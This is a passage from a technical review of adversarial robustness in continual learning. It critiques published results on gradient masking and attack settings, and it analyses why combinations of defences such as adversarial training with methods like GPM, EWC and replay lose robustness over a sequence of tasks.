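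Masking is a plausible explanation for the drop, but it hasn't been established. Ru and colleagues report the drop without explaining it, and they don't say which of AutoAttack's four components caused it. If Square alone had caused most of it, the case for masking would be strong. The gap appears again on Rotated MNIST (76.5% under PGD and 11.9% under AutoAttack) but not on Split-CIFAR100, where GEM scored 19.4% and 21.2%.

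The table of just-learned accuracies also suggests that PGD may not have used its full budget of 40/255. With that budget, PGD should have lowered accuracy much more than AutoAttack did with 20/255, yet for plain training the two results are within half a point of each other. FGSM, with a single step of 25/255, even lowered accuracy more than PGD did for the models trained with GEM and GPM. These results would fit a run of about ten PGD steps, which could change a pixel value by only 20/255. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't record the number of steps.

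### One step that beats a hundred

SHIELD, the method of Krukowski and colleagues, shows what looks like a classic sign of masking. Its accuracy on Split-CIFAR100 was 45.37% under FGSM, but 59.77% under PGD and 60.91% under AutoAttack.

Krukowski and colleagues attribute the low FGSM scores to a mismatch between the attack's budget and the one used in training. They trained the model to resist changes of up to 0.005, or about 1.3/255. On this benchmark, FGSM's budget was 4/255, about three times the training budget, while AutoAttack's was 2/255. A one-step attack with twice the budget can easily reduce accuracy more than a better attack does, so the low scores are not evidence of gradient masking, but they don't rule it out either. Ruling it out would require FGSM and PGD results at the same budget.

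If PGD had used the budget of 4/255 that Ru and colleagues apparently intended, it should have done at least as much damage as FGSM. Krukowski and colleagues probably read the settings differently. For their Tiny-ImageNet experiment, they describe δ = 4/255 as the step size and give 2/255 as the budget. Each step is then twice the budget, so PGD can only move each pixel between the two ends of its allowed range.

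Their MNIST results support this reading:

| Model and setting | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD with Interval MixUp, task known | 97.96% | 79.09% | 97.44% | 80.08% |
| HNET, task unknown | 93.97% | 12.02% | 89.16% | 3.96% |

Both rows are for Permuted MNIST. Interval MixUp is an addition to SHIELD's training, and HNET is a similar continual learner without SHIELD's defence. HNET's accuracy fell to 12% under a single FGSM step of 25/255, so 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 40/255 would be unlikely to leave it at 89%. That result would make sense if the budget were 2/255 and the step size 40/255, because the changes would be tiny. Krukowski and colleagues don't state the PGD budget for this benchmark, so this explanation is an inference.

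If it is right, their PGD column can't be compared with the PGD results they copied from Ru and colleagues. On Permuted MNIST, SHIELD with Interval MixUp scores 97.44% under PGD, against 81.2% for double gradient projection (DGP), the method Ru and colleagues designed. Under AutoAttack, where both studies give the same budget, DGP scores higher, at 81.6% against SHIELD's 80.08%. On Split-CIFAR100, SHIELD still leads under AutoAttack, at 60.91% against 36.6%.

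### When AutoAttack leaves more accuracy than PGD

Mi and colleagues used the same budget for both attacks, but there is a different problem with their results. They combined experience replay with adversarial training on Split-CIFAR100, with a buffer of 500 examples. In the task-incremental setting, accuracy was 17.35% under PGD-20 and 19.56% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack doesn't include PGD-20, so it isn't guaranteed to produce a lower score. But its first component is a more refined version of the same search, so it is suspicious that the simpler attack lowered accuracy by about two points more. The standard deviations across training runs are about 0.1 points, too small to explain the gap.

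The pattern extends well beyond one row. Across the three benchmarks, Mi and colleagues report 32 pairs of scores per setting for their standard network, ResNet18. In the class-incremental setting, AutoAttack left less accuracy than PGD-20 in all 32. In the task-incremental setting it left more in 29. Whatever the cause, it has to do with the task-incremental setting. (In two further pairs, for a vision transformer on Split-CIFAR10, the order was normal in both settings.)

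One possible cause is that the attack didn't use the image's task label. Suppose the image shows a cat, and the attack raises the output for "lorry", a class from another task, above the output for "cat". This would be a success for an attack that uses all 100 outputs. But the task-incremental score compares "cat" only with the nine other classes in its task, so the model may still be scored as correct. The problem can't arise in the class-incremental setting, where the score compares all the outputs.

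The simplest version of this explanation doesn't fit the published numbers. AutoAttack's public code skips images that the model already misclassifies and returns them unaltered. On clean images, this model scored 11.94% when it had to choose among all 100 classes and 52.71% when it knew the task, so it classified 40.8% of images correctly only when it knew the task. A standard run on all 100 outputs would have left these images unaltered, and they would all have counted as correct in the task-incremental score, making it at least 40.8%. The published score is 19.56%.

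Standard AutoAttack also can't be restricted to the current task's classes on every benchmark. Each Split-CIFAR10 task has two classes, and the targeted DLR loss needs four outputs, so Mi and colleagues must have adapted AutoAttack for that benchmark. A version that altered every image but still targeted the wrong set of classes could explain the Split-CIFAR100 scores. They don't specify in their supplement which outputs either attack used, so the cause is undocumented.

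Both scores are upper limits on robust accuracy for the same model and budget, so the lower one is the better estimate. In these task-incremental results, the lower score is usually PGD-20's, even though AutoAttack is generally considered the stronger attack.

### Why adaptive attacks are still needed

AutoAttack is a general test, and its designers could not anticipate every defence. In an adaptive attack, the tester studies how a particular defence works and builds an attack against its weakest part. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, 2020) broke thirteen published defences this way, although many of the defences' designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

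Continual learning adds components that a general attack may not target. When the task isn't given, SHIELD generates one network per task, runs the image through all of them, and uses the most certain prediction. An attacker could try to make a wrong network more certain without changing the right network's prediction. An attack aimed only at the right network's prediction would not search for this failure.

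Mi and colleagues tested their method with adaptive attacks. During training, the method shifts the network's outputs so that new classes interfere less with old ones, and the adaptive versions of PGD-20 and AutoAttack included the same shift. On Split-CIFAR10 in the class-incremental setting, with a buffer of 200, accuracy was 18.35% under ordinary AutoAttack and 41.76% under the adaptive version. Clean accuracy was 43.34%, so the adaptive attack lowered it by only 1.58 percentage points.

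Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the shift weakened the attack, and suggest that the attack overfits to the shifted outputs. Alternatively, AutoAttack may have skipped images that the shifted outputs got wrong but the unshifted model classified correctly. Either way, the experiment isn't evidence of robustness. An adaptive attack is useful only if it finds failures that the standard one missed, and the ordinary score of 18.35% remains the best estimate.

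Their test with RayS, an attack that uses only the model's final label, is more informative. For replay with TRADES and the same small buffer, they report a "defense success rate" of 7.55%, while AutoAttack left 15.53% accuracy in the class-incremental setting. If the rate means robust accuracy in that setting, an attack without gradients left about half as much accuracy as AutoAttack, which is one of the warning signs above. Mi and colleagues also name gradient masking as a problem of robust replay. With their method added, the two figures are much closer, at 17.49% and 18.35%.

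### Attackers who hold an earlier version of the model

All the attacks described so far use the model's current weights. A model that keeps learning leaves old versions behind, for example on devices that nobody has updated. An attacker may have one of these old versions and use it to make adversarial images for the current version. Kim and Lee (2025) call this a stage-transferred attack.

The two-input classifier shows how such an attack can fail. An attacker who has the old weights, (1, 0), lowers the first value by 0.25 and leaves the second alone because its weight is 0. After the update to (1, 5), the altered input scores 0.75 and the answer is still "yes", although an attack computed on the new weights would flip it. Stored adversarial images can therefore make a continual learner look much more robust than it is.

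The same example shows that an image can become adversarial after the model is updated. Suppose the attacker also lowers the second value by 0.25. Under the old weights, the score is still 0.75, so the attacker seems to gain nothing. Under the new weights, the score is 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5. The attacker has to guess the direction of the update, because with new weights of (1, −5), the same change would have raised the score to 2. Liu and colleagues (2026) study attacks designed in advance to survive class-incremental updates.

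Old adversarial images are more likely to keep working if the weights change little. For a linear score with weights w, an update Δw and an adversarial change δ, the new score of the old adversarial image is

$$(w+\Delta w)\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot(x+\delta) + \Delta w\cdot x + \Delta w\cdot\delta.$$

The first term on the right is the old model's score for the image that fooled it. GPM keeps the second term close to zero on old data. The third can't be larger than ε times the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. If the update is small, the score hardly changes and the image still fools the model. A method that preserves the model's correct answers on old images can also preserve its mistakes on nearby adversarial images. In a deep network this holds only approximately, because updating one layer also changes the input to the next.

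A stage-transferred attack is a useful check on whether a fresh attack works, but it can't replace one, because an ideal attack on the current weights would do at least as much damage with the same budget. Anyone who fills in a robust accuracy matrix row by row has already made adversarial images at every stage, and running them through the final model takes little compute. If these images fool the final model more often than the fresh attack does, the fresh attack has missed adversarial examples, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high.

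## What happens when a standard defence is combined with a standard continual-learning method?

A continual learner trained without a defence has almost no robustness to begin with. In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) attacked seven continual-learning methods, including EWC and SI, in the task-, domain- and class-incremental settings. They used FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest input change that produces a label the attacker has chosen. They report that in every setting an attacker could easily make the model mistake any class, old or new, for a chosen class from another task.

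Remembering old tasks better does not by itself protect a model from adversarial attacks. When Mi and colleagues enlarged the buffer of undefended experience replay (ER) on Split-CIFAR10 from 200 to 5,120 examples, class-incremental clean accuracy rose from 48.80% to 83.34%, but robust accuracy stayed near zero (0.27% and 0.08%, respectively).

The simplest way to add a defence is to leave both methods as they are and run them together. With input gradient regularisation and EWC, for example, the training program minimises

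$$H(y,\hat{y}) + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_x H(y,\hat{y})\rVert + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_j^{*})^2.$$

The first two terms are the defended loss on the current task. The third is EWC's penalty, where θⱼ* is the earlier value of weight θⱼ, Fⱼ is the weight's estimated importance and μ sets the penalty's strength. GPM applies its usual projection to the gradient of the defended loss.

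### Input gradient regularisation with six continual-learning methods

Ru and colleagues combined input gradient regularisation with plain sequential training and with six continual-learning methods. On Permuted MNIST, they trained a small fully connected network on ten tasks, making ten passes through each task's data, and averaged the results over five runs. In the table below, the just-learned figures come from the identity derived earlier, and AutoAttack had a budget of 20/255.

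| Method added to the defence | AutoAttack, just learned | AutoAttack, end | Clean, just learned | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 81.6% | 14.1% | 96.2% | 36.8% |
| SI | 82.7% | 14.3% | 97.2% | 36.9% |
| A-GEM | 76.2% | 14.1% | 97.0% | 48.4% |
| EWC | 81.7% | 39.4% | 95.7% | 84.9% |
| GEM | 77.8% | 12.1% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| OGD | 84.5% | 19.7% | 98.1% | 46.8% |
| GPM | 80.3% | 70.4% | 98.1% | 97.2% |

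All seven models became robust to this attack on each new task, with accuracies between 76% and 85%. By the end of the sequence, GPM had kept most of that robustness and EWC about half, while the other five models averaged below 20% across all tasks. These averages include the last task, which the models had only just learned. If plain training reached a typical robust accuracy of about 82% on that task, it averaged only about 7% on the nine earlier tasks, less than the 10% expected from guessing.

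Clean accuracy is a poor guide to this loss, as the two-input example suggested. On earlier tasks, the model with EWC lost 12 points of clean accuracy and 47 points of robust accuracy. With GPM, the losses were one point and 11 points. The gap was largest with GEM, where the model lost one point on clean images and 73 points under AutoAttack, although PGD barely detected the loss, as the previous section described.

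Rotated MNIST gave nearly the same ranking, with 68.8% for GPM, 45.1% for EWC and less than 20% for the rest. But the AutoAttack accuracy and backward transfer for A-GEM and OGD are identical to those on Permuted MNIST. Two different benchmarks are unlikely to produce such a match, so this may be a copying error, though it affects only methods that did badly on both.

The combinations kept less on Split-CIFAR100, where Ru and colleagues used a convolutional network and an AutoAttack budget of 2/255:

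| Method added to the defence | AutoAttack, just learned | AutoAttack, end | Clean, just learned | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 50.8% | 10.3% | 63.5% | 19.4% |
| SI | 53.5% | 13.0% | 63.0% | 19.8% |
| A-GEM | 54.0% | 12.6% | 63.9% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 51.3% | 12.6% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| GEM | 50.9% | 21.2% | 59.4% | 47.7% |
| OGD | 52.3% | 11.8% | 63.9% | 18.9% |
| GPM | 46.1% | 34.4% | 62.7% | 53.7% |

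GPM again finished highest. Its disadvantage on newly learned tasks was five points in robustness but less than one point on clean images, so restricting the weights seems to have reduced robustness on new tasks more than it reduced ordinary accuracy. EWC had preserved about half the robustness on Permuted MNIST but preserved almost none here, finishing only 2.3 points above plain training.

Ru and colleagues noticed that several methods performed much like plain training and suggested that the defence had interfered with them. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they didn't run the same methods without a defence. They also used one penalty strength for EWC and another for SI on all four benchmarks. A penalty that is too weak would also give results close to plain training.

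### Two other defences on Permuted MNIST

The same group also tried adversarial training in its weaker, single-step form. They combined it with GEM and GPM, the methods that had done best in their first experiments, and plotted accuracy after each task. Neither combination stayed robust to PGD and AutoAttack, so GPM's good result with input gradient regularisation doesn't necessarily carry over to another defence.

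Defensive distillation trains one network on the true labels and then a second to reproduce the first one's output probabilities. Ru and colleagues found that GPM's clean accuracy fell faster over the sequence with this defence than with either of the other two defences. Under distillation, the accuracy of GEM and GPM stayed close to that of plain training, so the continual-learning methods had lost most of their benefit even on unaltered images.

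### Adversarial training with replay

Mi and colleagues provide the two controls missing from those experiments. They trained each replay method with and without multi-step adversarial training, and trained a reference model on all the data at once. The table below gives their results on Split-CIFAR10 under PGD-20 with a budget of 8/255. "Clean accuracy lost" is how many percentage points lower a learner's clean accuracy is with the defence than without it.

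| Learner with adversarial training | Examples stored | Robust, class-incremental | Robust, task-incremental | Clean accuracy lost, class-incremental | Clean accuracy lost, task-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | all | 50.93% | 74.63% | 12.5 | 3.4 |
| Plain sequential training | 0 | 15.65% | 27.71% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| ER | 200 | 17.86% | 44.30% | 20.6 | 8.4 |
| DER++ | 200 | 14.46% | 36.82% | 20.1 | 8.8 |
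| X-DER | 200 | 16.82% | 60.83% | 26.9 | 13.5 |
| ER | 5,120 | 27.28% | 56.59% | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| DER++ | 5,120 | 26.95% | 54.26% | 17.1 | 4.2 |
| X-DER | 5,120 | 19.24% | 64.11% | 35.6 | 14.3 |

X-DER is an extension of DER++ that also limits how much training on new classes can change the outputs for past and future ones.

In the class-incremental setting, replay with 200 examples hardly improves on plain sequential training, which uses no continual-learning method. ER scores 2.2 points higher and DER++ slightly lower. All three score below 20%, which a model could reach by getting everything right on the last task and nothing right on the others. Plain sequential training scores 15.65%, equivalent to 78% on the last task and 0% on the rest.

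DER++ is more accurate than ER on unaltered images. With a buffer of 200 examples and no defence, its accuracy was 65.55%, compared with 48.80% for ER. But with adversarial training, DER++ was less robust than ER in both settings and with both buffer sizes. A researcher who chose between them by their usual benchmark scores would therefore have picked the less robust combination.

When the model knows the task, X-DER with 200 examples is more robust than ER with 5,120, but X-DER falls behind ER in the class-incremental setting, where the model doesn't know the task. Mi and colleagues attribute the DER family's weak class-incremental results to difficulty in learning new tasks, and their forgetting scores are consistent with this. In the class-incremental setting with 200 examples, the limit derived earlier implies that X-DER's robust accuracy on tasks it has just learned is at most 39%, whereas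 ER's could be as high as 73.5%.

The defence also lowers clean accuracy more when a model learns tasks in sequence than when it learns them jointly. In the class-incremental setting, joint training lost 12.5 points, and the replay methods in the table lost between 17 and 36. When the task was known, joint training lost 3.4 points and the replay methods lost between 4 and 14.

Other versions of adversarial training didn't close the class-incremental gap. With ER and 200 examples, TRADES reached 15.72%, and two more recent versions reached 15.14% and 16.65%. When the task was known, TRADES did better than standard adversarial training, at 51.33% compared with 44.30%. When the task was unknown, its clean accuracy was slightly lower with a buffer of 5,120 examples, at 20.36%, than with 200.

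Selecting the stored images more carefully didn't help either. Mi and colleagues tested GSS, which selects examples by their gradients, and ASER, which uses Shapley values, a measure of how much each example contributes. With standard adversarial training and 200 examples, GSS reached 16.67% and ASER 14.06%, both below the 17.86% of ordinary replay.

### A wider range of methods, with and without stored examples

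In *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (2025), Cho, Lee and Kim made a broader comparison in the class-incremental setting. They trained with ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/255. For every method, they tried five values of its adjustable weights and reported the best result, so a poor choice of weights is less likely to explain the results here than in the experiments with input gradient regularisation.

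Several of the combinations use knowledge distillation, in which the new model learns to reproduce the previous model's outputs. The purpose is to preserve old knowledge, unlike in defensive distillation. LwF (learning without forgetting) applies knowledge distillation to the new task's images. LwF-MC also treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question, and applies the loss for new labels only to the new classes. iCaRL adds stored examples to LwF-MC, and LUCIR also distils the network's internal features. In I-AdaAD, the new model learns to match the previous one on both attacked and unaltered images. ER-ACE uses replay without distillation, and its loss for new images compares only the classes in the current batch.

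Each cell in the table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Method with adversarial training | Examples stored | Split-CIFAR10 | Split-CIFAR100 | Split-SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0 | 18.98 / 16.27 | 8.14 / 4.73 | 19.10 / 6.45 |
| EWC (online version) | 0 | 18.08 / 8.16 | 6.62 / 2.68 | 11.12 / 4.65 |
| SI | 0 | 18.40 / 15.50 | 8.45 / 5.26 | 18.50 / 6.65 |
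| LwF | 0 | 18.98 / 16.28 | 8.28 / 5.03 | 19.16 / 6.22 |
| LwF-MC | 0 | 40.24 / 14.77 | 27.16 / 6.54 | 58.02 / 3.20 |
| Stored examples added to the training data | 2,000 | 52.73 / 23.86 | 19.32 / 7.20 | 62.76 / 18.62 |
| ER-ACE | 2,000 | 62.93 / 19.57 | 31.87 / 6.74 | 78.36 / 26.68 |
| DER++ | 2,000 | 27.75 / 16.02 | 19.78 / 6.95 | 32.27 / 7.50 |
| iCaRL | 2,000 | 57.78 / 25.87 | 36.47 / 8.20 | 76.47 / 17.13 |
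| LUCIR | 2,000 | 62.90 / 26.12 | 23.88 / 7.74 | 61.04 / 20.28 |
| I-AdaAD | 2,000 | 52.06 / 27.10 | 20.19 / 7.66 | 56.25 / 15.78 |

Without stored examples, none of the four continual-learning methods improved on plain adversarial training by more than two points, and EWC made the result clearly worse. Cho and colleagues report that on Split-CIFAR100, clean and robust accuracy on the first task collapsed completely after later training for every baseline except EWC. EWC retained some of that accuracy but learned new tasks less well. Its accuracy under PGD on tasks it had just learned works out at about 21%, roughly half the 40% of plain training.

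LwF-MC on SVHN shows how far clean and robust accuracy can differ. The model still recognised 58.02% of unaltered house-number images, three times as many as with plain training, but only 3.20% under AutoAttack. A conventional continual-learning benchmark would have counted this as a large success because it measures only clean accuracy.

Models with similar average accuracy can also perform differently on individual tasks. On Split-CIFAR10, LwF-MC and plain training had almost the same final accuracy under PGD, at 15.85% and 16.30%. The identity gives just-learned accuracies of 43% and 74%, respectively. If the last task was typical, LwF-MC kept about 9% accuracy on the earlier tasks and plain training about 2%. Compared with plain training, LwF-MC lost about as much on the newest task as it gained on the earlier tasks combined.

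The same calculation is more favourable to iCaRL with 2,000 stored examples. Its accuracy on newly learned tasks was only 38%, but its accuracy on earlier tasks was still about 25%. The simpler combination, which adds the stored examples to the training data, fell from 72% on new tasks to about 12% on earlier ones. iCaRL leads by only three points in average PGD accuracy, but its advantage is larger for a user who needs equal protection on old and new classes.

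No combination was best on every dataset. I-AdaAD led on Split-CIFAR10 and ER-ACE on SVHN. On Split-CIFAR100, the highest AutoAttack score among the direct combinations was 8.68%, from TRADES with stored examples. Cho and colleagues don't report joint training, so the combinations can be compared with each other but not with a model trained on all the data at once.

### How much do more stored examples help?

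Both adversarial-training studies tested ER on Split-CIFAR10 with ResNet18, the same training budget and PGD-20. Cho and colleagues also report results in their appendix for a buffer of 500 of the 50,000 training images, so the two studies together cover a wide range of buffer sizes.

| Examples stored | Study | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mi and colleagues | 19.34% | 15.65% |
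| 0 | Cho and colleagues | 18.98% | 16.30% |
| 200 | Mi and colleagues | 28.18% | 17.86% |
| 500 | Cho and colleagues | 32.77% | 17.99% |
| 2,000 | Cho and colleagues | 52.03% | 24.23% |
| 5,120 | Mi and colleagues | 61.88% | 27.28% |
| All (joint training) | Mi and colleagues | 79.33% | 50.93% |

Replay recovers much more of the lost clean accuracy than of the lost robustness. With about a tenth of the training data in the buffer, it closes 71% of the gap in clean accuracy between plain sequential training and joint training, but only 33% of the gap in robust accuracy. Storing more images helps, but a buffer size chosen by looking at clean accuracy would be far too small for robustness.

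The agreement between the two groups makes this pattern more credible. On Split-CIFAR100 with 2,000 examples, their results for ER under PGD-20 are also close, at 7.20% and 7.00%. Their results for other methods are less consistent. DER++ had a clean accuracy of 27.75% with 2,000 examples in one study and 45.43% with only 200 in the other. Cho and colleagues compare their iCaRL result, 25.87% accuracy under AutoAttack, with the 16.71% that Bai and colleagues published in 2023 for the same benchmark and buffer size. This nine-point difference between two implementations of the same combination is larger than most of the differences between methods in the table, so the exact rankings are uncertain.

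### Where combining the methods does help

When the task was unknown, ER with 200 examples was only about two points more robust than plain sequential training with the same defence, so nearly all of its robustness came from the defence rather than from replay.

Continual-learning methods help much more when the model is given the task identity. On Split-CIFAR10, X-DER with 200 examples was 33 points more robust than plain sequential training with the same defence, and came within 14 points of joint training. ER with TRADES and 5,120 examples reached 64.36%, almost the same as the best X-DER result. Joint training was 25 points above the 50% chance level, and the two best combinations were about 14 points above it.

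On Split-CIFAR100, where chance accuracy is 10%, ER with TRADES and 500 examples reached 26.89% accuracy under PGD-20 with the task known. ER with standard adversarial training reached 17.35%. Mi and colleagues don't give a joint-training figure for this benchmark.

The largest gains came from GPM with input gradient regularisation. Under AutoAttack, it finished 56 points above plain training on Permuted MNIST and 24 points above on Split-CIFAR100, without replaying any old images. Both results are for a known task or task-specific first layers, with attack budgets well below the usual ones. None of the three studies that added a defence tested GPM with multi-step adversarial training at 8/255, so it is unknown whether the most successful combination would remain effective under the conditions used to test replay.

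## Why do the combinations fall short?

Most of the standard combinations protected a new task at first but lost that protection as training went on. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can apply to the same model. The evidence for them ranges from controlled experiments to a resemblance between two accuracy curves.

### Preserving outputs does not preserve sensitivity

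Take the two-input classifier again, which answers "yes" when its score w·x is above 0. An attacker with budget ε can lower the score to

$$w\cdot x-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. On the input x = (1, 0), with a budget of 0.2, the update (0, 5) that changed the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 5) lowers this worst-case score from 0.8 to 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.2. An update of the form (0, b) never changes the output on x, whatever the size of b, but the attacker wins as soon as b is larger than 4 in either direction.

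In a deep network, the chain rule splits the slope of the loss into two factors, as Ru and colleagues point out:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y}\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x}.$$

GPM holds the outputs ŷ nearly constant on old data, and this also fixes the first factor. It does nothing to fix the second, the sensitivity of the outputs to the pixels, which input gradient regularisation helped to reduce when the model learned the task. Ru and colleagues derive an extra condition that would hold the second factor constant too. For layer l, with X the images and Xˡ the input that reaches the layer, it is

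$$\frac{\partial X^{l}}{\partial X}\,\Delta W^{l}=0.$$

In the first layer, Xˡ is the image itself, so the derivative is the identity matrix and the condition becomes ΔW = 0, which means the layer can't change at all. The two-input classifier has only one layer, which is why any change to its weights alters its sensitivity. Deeper layers can still change to some extent. Ru and colleagues found that freezing a shared first layer seriously reduced the network's ability to learn, so they gave each task its own first layer.

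GPM's results on Permuted MNIST fit this explanation. The model finished with 97.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 70.4% under AutoAttack, and on earlier tasks it lost only one point on unaltered images but 11 on attacked ones. On Split-CIFAR100, it lost 10 points on unaltered images and 13 on attacked ones, so ordinary forgetting could account for much of the lost robustness.

Even on Permuted MNIST, the link isn't exact. GPM protects only the directions that account for 95% to 99% of the variation in a layer's inputs, so the model's outputs on earlier tasks still shift a little. Some of the 11 points may come from these shifts, which can bring an image closer to the decision boundary without making the model more sensitive.

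### Attacks on new images push old classes down harder

Adversarial training can also speed up ordinary forgetting. The reason Mi and colleagues give follows from the gradient of the standard loss. Let hᵢ be the network's raw output for class i. The softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss depends on the probability of the true class y:

$$f_i=\frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}},\qquad L=-\log f_y=-h_y+\log\sum_j e^{h_j}.$$

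Differentiating with respect to one output gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}=f_i-\mathbf{1}[i=y],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 for the true class and 0 for any other. Training moves the outputs against this gradient. It therefore raises the true class and lowers every wrong class in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. An attack on a new image reduces the probability of the true class, so the wrong classes gain probability between them. If an old class gains, the next training step pushes that class down harder.

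Suppose a model that already knows cats is learning to recognise ships and lorries, and the training image shows a lorry.

| Image | Outputs (cat, ship, lorry) | Gradient for cat | Gradient for ship | Gradient for lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0, 0, 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.21 |
| Attack raises "cat" | 1, 0, 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | −0.58 |
| Attack raises "ship" | 0, 1, 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | −0.58 |

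When the attack raises the cat output, the downward push on "cat" is about four times as strong as for the unaltered image.

This push affects real cat photographs because they share the final layer with the lorries. That layer computes the cat score as w_cat·φ(x), where φ(x) stands for the features that the rest of the network extracts from an image. A training step with learning rate η on the attacked lorry x̃ changes the cat score of an old photograph x₀ by

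$$-\eta\, f_{\text{cat}}\;\phi(\tilde x)\cdot\phi(x_0).$$

In ResNet18, the network Mi and colleagues used, these features can't be negative. The change in the cat weights can therefore only lower an old photograph's cat score or leave it unchanged.

To check the argument, Mi and colleagues measured the size of the gradient at the final layer while training a model on Split-CIFAR10 with experience replay, adversarial training and a 200-example buffer. Adversarial images consistently produced larger gradients than clean ones, for both the current task and stored examples. They published the results as curves, without a table of values.

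But larger gradients are weak evidence for this explanation, because attacked images have a higher loss and would tend to produce larger gradients in any model, including a jointly trained one. A gradient's total size also doesn't show which class receives the push. In the lorry example, the length of the gradient over the three outputs is 0.26 for the unaltered image and 0.73 for both attacked ones, although the push on "cat" is much stronger in one than in the other. A better test would record the gradient for the old classes separately. It would probably show the strongest effect early in each task, when the model still gives old classes a high probability on new images. Mi and colleagues also expect the effect to be greatest then.

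The difference between the two test settings is more informative. When the model knows the task, it compares only the classes within that task, so lowering all their scores together does no harm. If the explanation is right, adversarial training should add less forgetting in this setting. For replay with 200 examples, it added 5.2 points of clean forgetting when the task was known and 20.6 when it wasn't. But the undefended learner also forgot much less when it knew the task, so other causes could produce the same pattern.

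An attack on a stored image, by contrast, tends to raise the scores of the new classes, so training pushes those scores down harder and helps to protect the old classes. Mi and colleagues report that adversarial training on stored images alone reduces forgetting on clean images, while adversarial training on all images increases it. They attribute the difference to the limited number of stored images. But their loss gives a batch of stored images as much weight as a batch of new ones, so the shortage probably matters because training keeps reusing the same few images.

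### A small buffer leads to poor attack directions

Mi and colleagues trained for 50 passes through each task's data, in batches of 32. A Split-CIFAR10 task has 10,000 images, which makes about 15,600 training steps per task. If every step also replays 32 stored images, the network trains on each image in a buffer of 200 about 2,500 times during a single task. With a buffer of 5,120, it trains on each stored image about 98 times, compared with 50 times for each new image. Random cropping and flipping add some variety, but the network can still come close to memorising 200 images.

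Memorisation matters more in adversarial training because the model's gradients are used to create training examples. If the network has overfitted the stored images, the loss surface around them may not resemble the surface around other images of the same class. An attack on a stored cat image then finds a weakness peculiar to that image, and training removes this weakness but does little for other cat images. Mi and colleagues call this problem a special form of gradient obfuscation, also called gradient masking.

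They support this by comparing the gradient directions of their continual learners with those of a jointly trained model, all adversarially trained. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The plotted values lie between 0.10 and 0.40, which correspond to angles of about 84 and 66 degrees. The learner with 5,120 stored examples is closer to the joint model than the one with 200. The agreement is poor but well above chance, since two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

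The comparison lacks a control. Two jointly trained models that start from different random weights will also have different gradients, and without measuring how similar those gradients are, one can't tell how much of the gap comes from the buffer. The continual learner is also much less accurate than the joint model, which would change its gradients even without masking.

Attacks that follow the gradient may still succeed when its direction differs, so a difference in direction isn't masking in the usual sense either. The scores for the finished models give mixed signs of masking. With standard adversarial training and 200 stored examples, accuracy in the class-incremental setting was 17.86% under PGD-20 and 16.94% under AutoAttack, so the stronger attack lowered accuracy only slightly further. With TRADES, the gradient-free attack RayS apparently did much more damage than AutoAttack. However,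 the explanation concerns the attacks made during training, which these scores don't measure.

A larger buffer may also help simply because it provides more data. Cho and colleagues note that adversarial training generally needs more data than ordinary training, and they list the shortage of data as a separate cause of poor robustness. A model trained on 200 old images could generalise badly even if every attack on those images pointed in the best direction. Enlarging the buffer improves both the attack directions and the supply of data, so it can't separate the two effects.

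### Do the penalties compete, or are they badly tuned?

Ru and colleagues suspected interference because EWC and several other methods performed much like plain training when combined with the defence. Their explanation is that EWC and input gradient regularisation each add a penalty to the loss, and the two penalties pull the weights in different directions.

For EWC, this resemblance depends on the benchmark and the attack. On Split-CIFAR100, EWC finished only 2.3 points above plain training under AutoAttack, but about 10 points above it under PGD and 11 on unaltered images. On the two MNIST benchmarks, EWC finished at least 25 points above plain training under AutoAttack.

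The settings are also evidence against conflict as the main cause. Ru and colleagues gave input gradient regularisation a weight of 50 on the MNIST benchmarks and 1 on Split-CIFAR100. If the defence were overpowering EWC, the results should be worse on the MNIST benchmarks, but EWC worked better there. The comparison is rough because the MNIST and Split-CIFAR100 benchmarks use different networks, and the same weight can have a different effect in each. That is also a reason to tune EWC separately for each network, but Ru and colleagues kept its strength at 10 throughout.

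Cho and colleagues had the reverse problem when they combined EWC with adversarial training. On Split-CIFAR100, their model learned each new task only about half as robustly as with plain training, so the EWC penalty was probably too strong. Poor tuning could easily produce both this result and the one in the other study, where EWC seemed to have almost no effect.

Cho and colleagues tried five hyperparameter values, one of which was zero. With a penalty strength of zero, EWC is the same as plain adversarial training, which reached 16.27% under AutoAttack on Split-CIFAR10. Their best result for EWC was 8.16%, so either the search didn't include the penalty strength, or they selected the best result by a measure other than performance under AutoAttack.

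EWC can also fail without any conflict or bad tuning, as the two-input classifier shows. If the classifier turns its score into a probability p with the logistic function, the Fisher information that EWC uses as the importance of weight j is

$$F_j=p(1-p)\,x_j^2.$$

For x = (1, 0), the importance of the second weight is zero, so EWC does not penalise the update (0, 5), whatever the penalty strength. Real images are rarely this extreme, but EWC can still assign too little importance to weights that have little effect on old outputs and a large effect on sensitivity. This would explain why EWC lost so much more robust accuracy than clean accuracy on Permuted MNIST.

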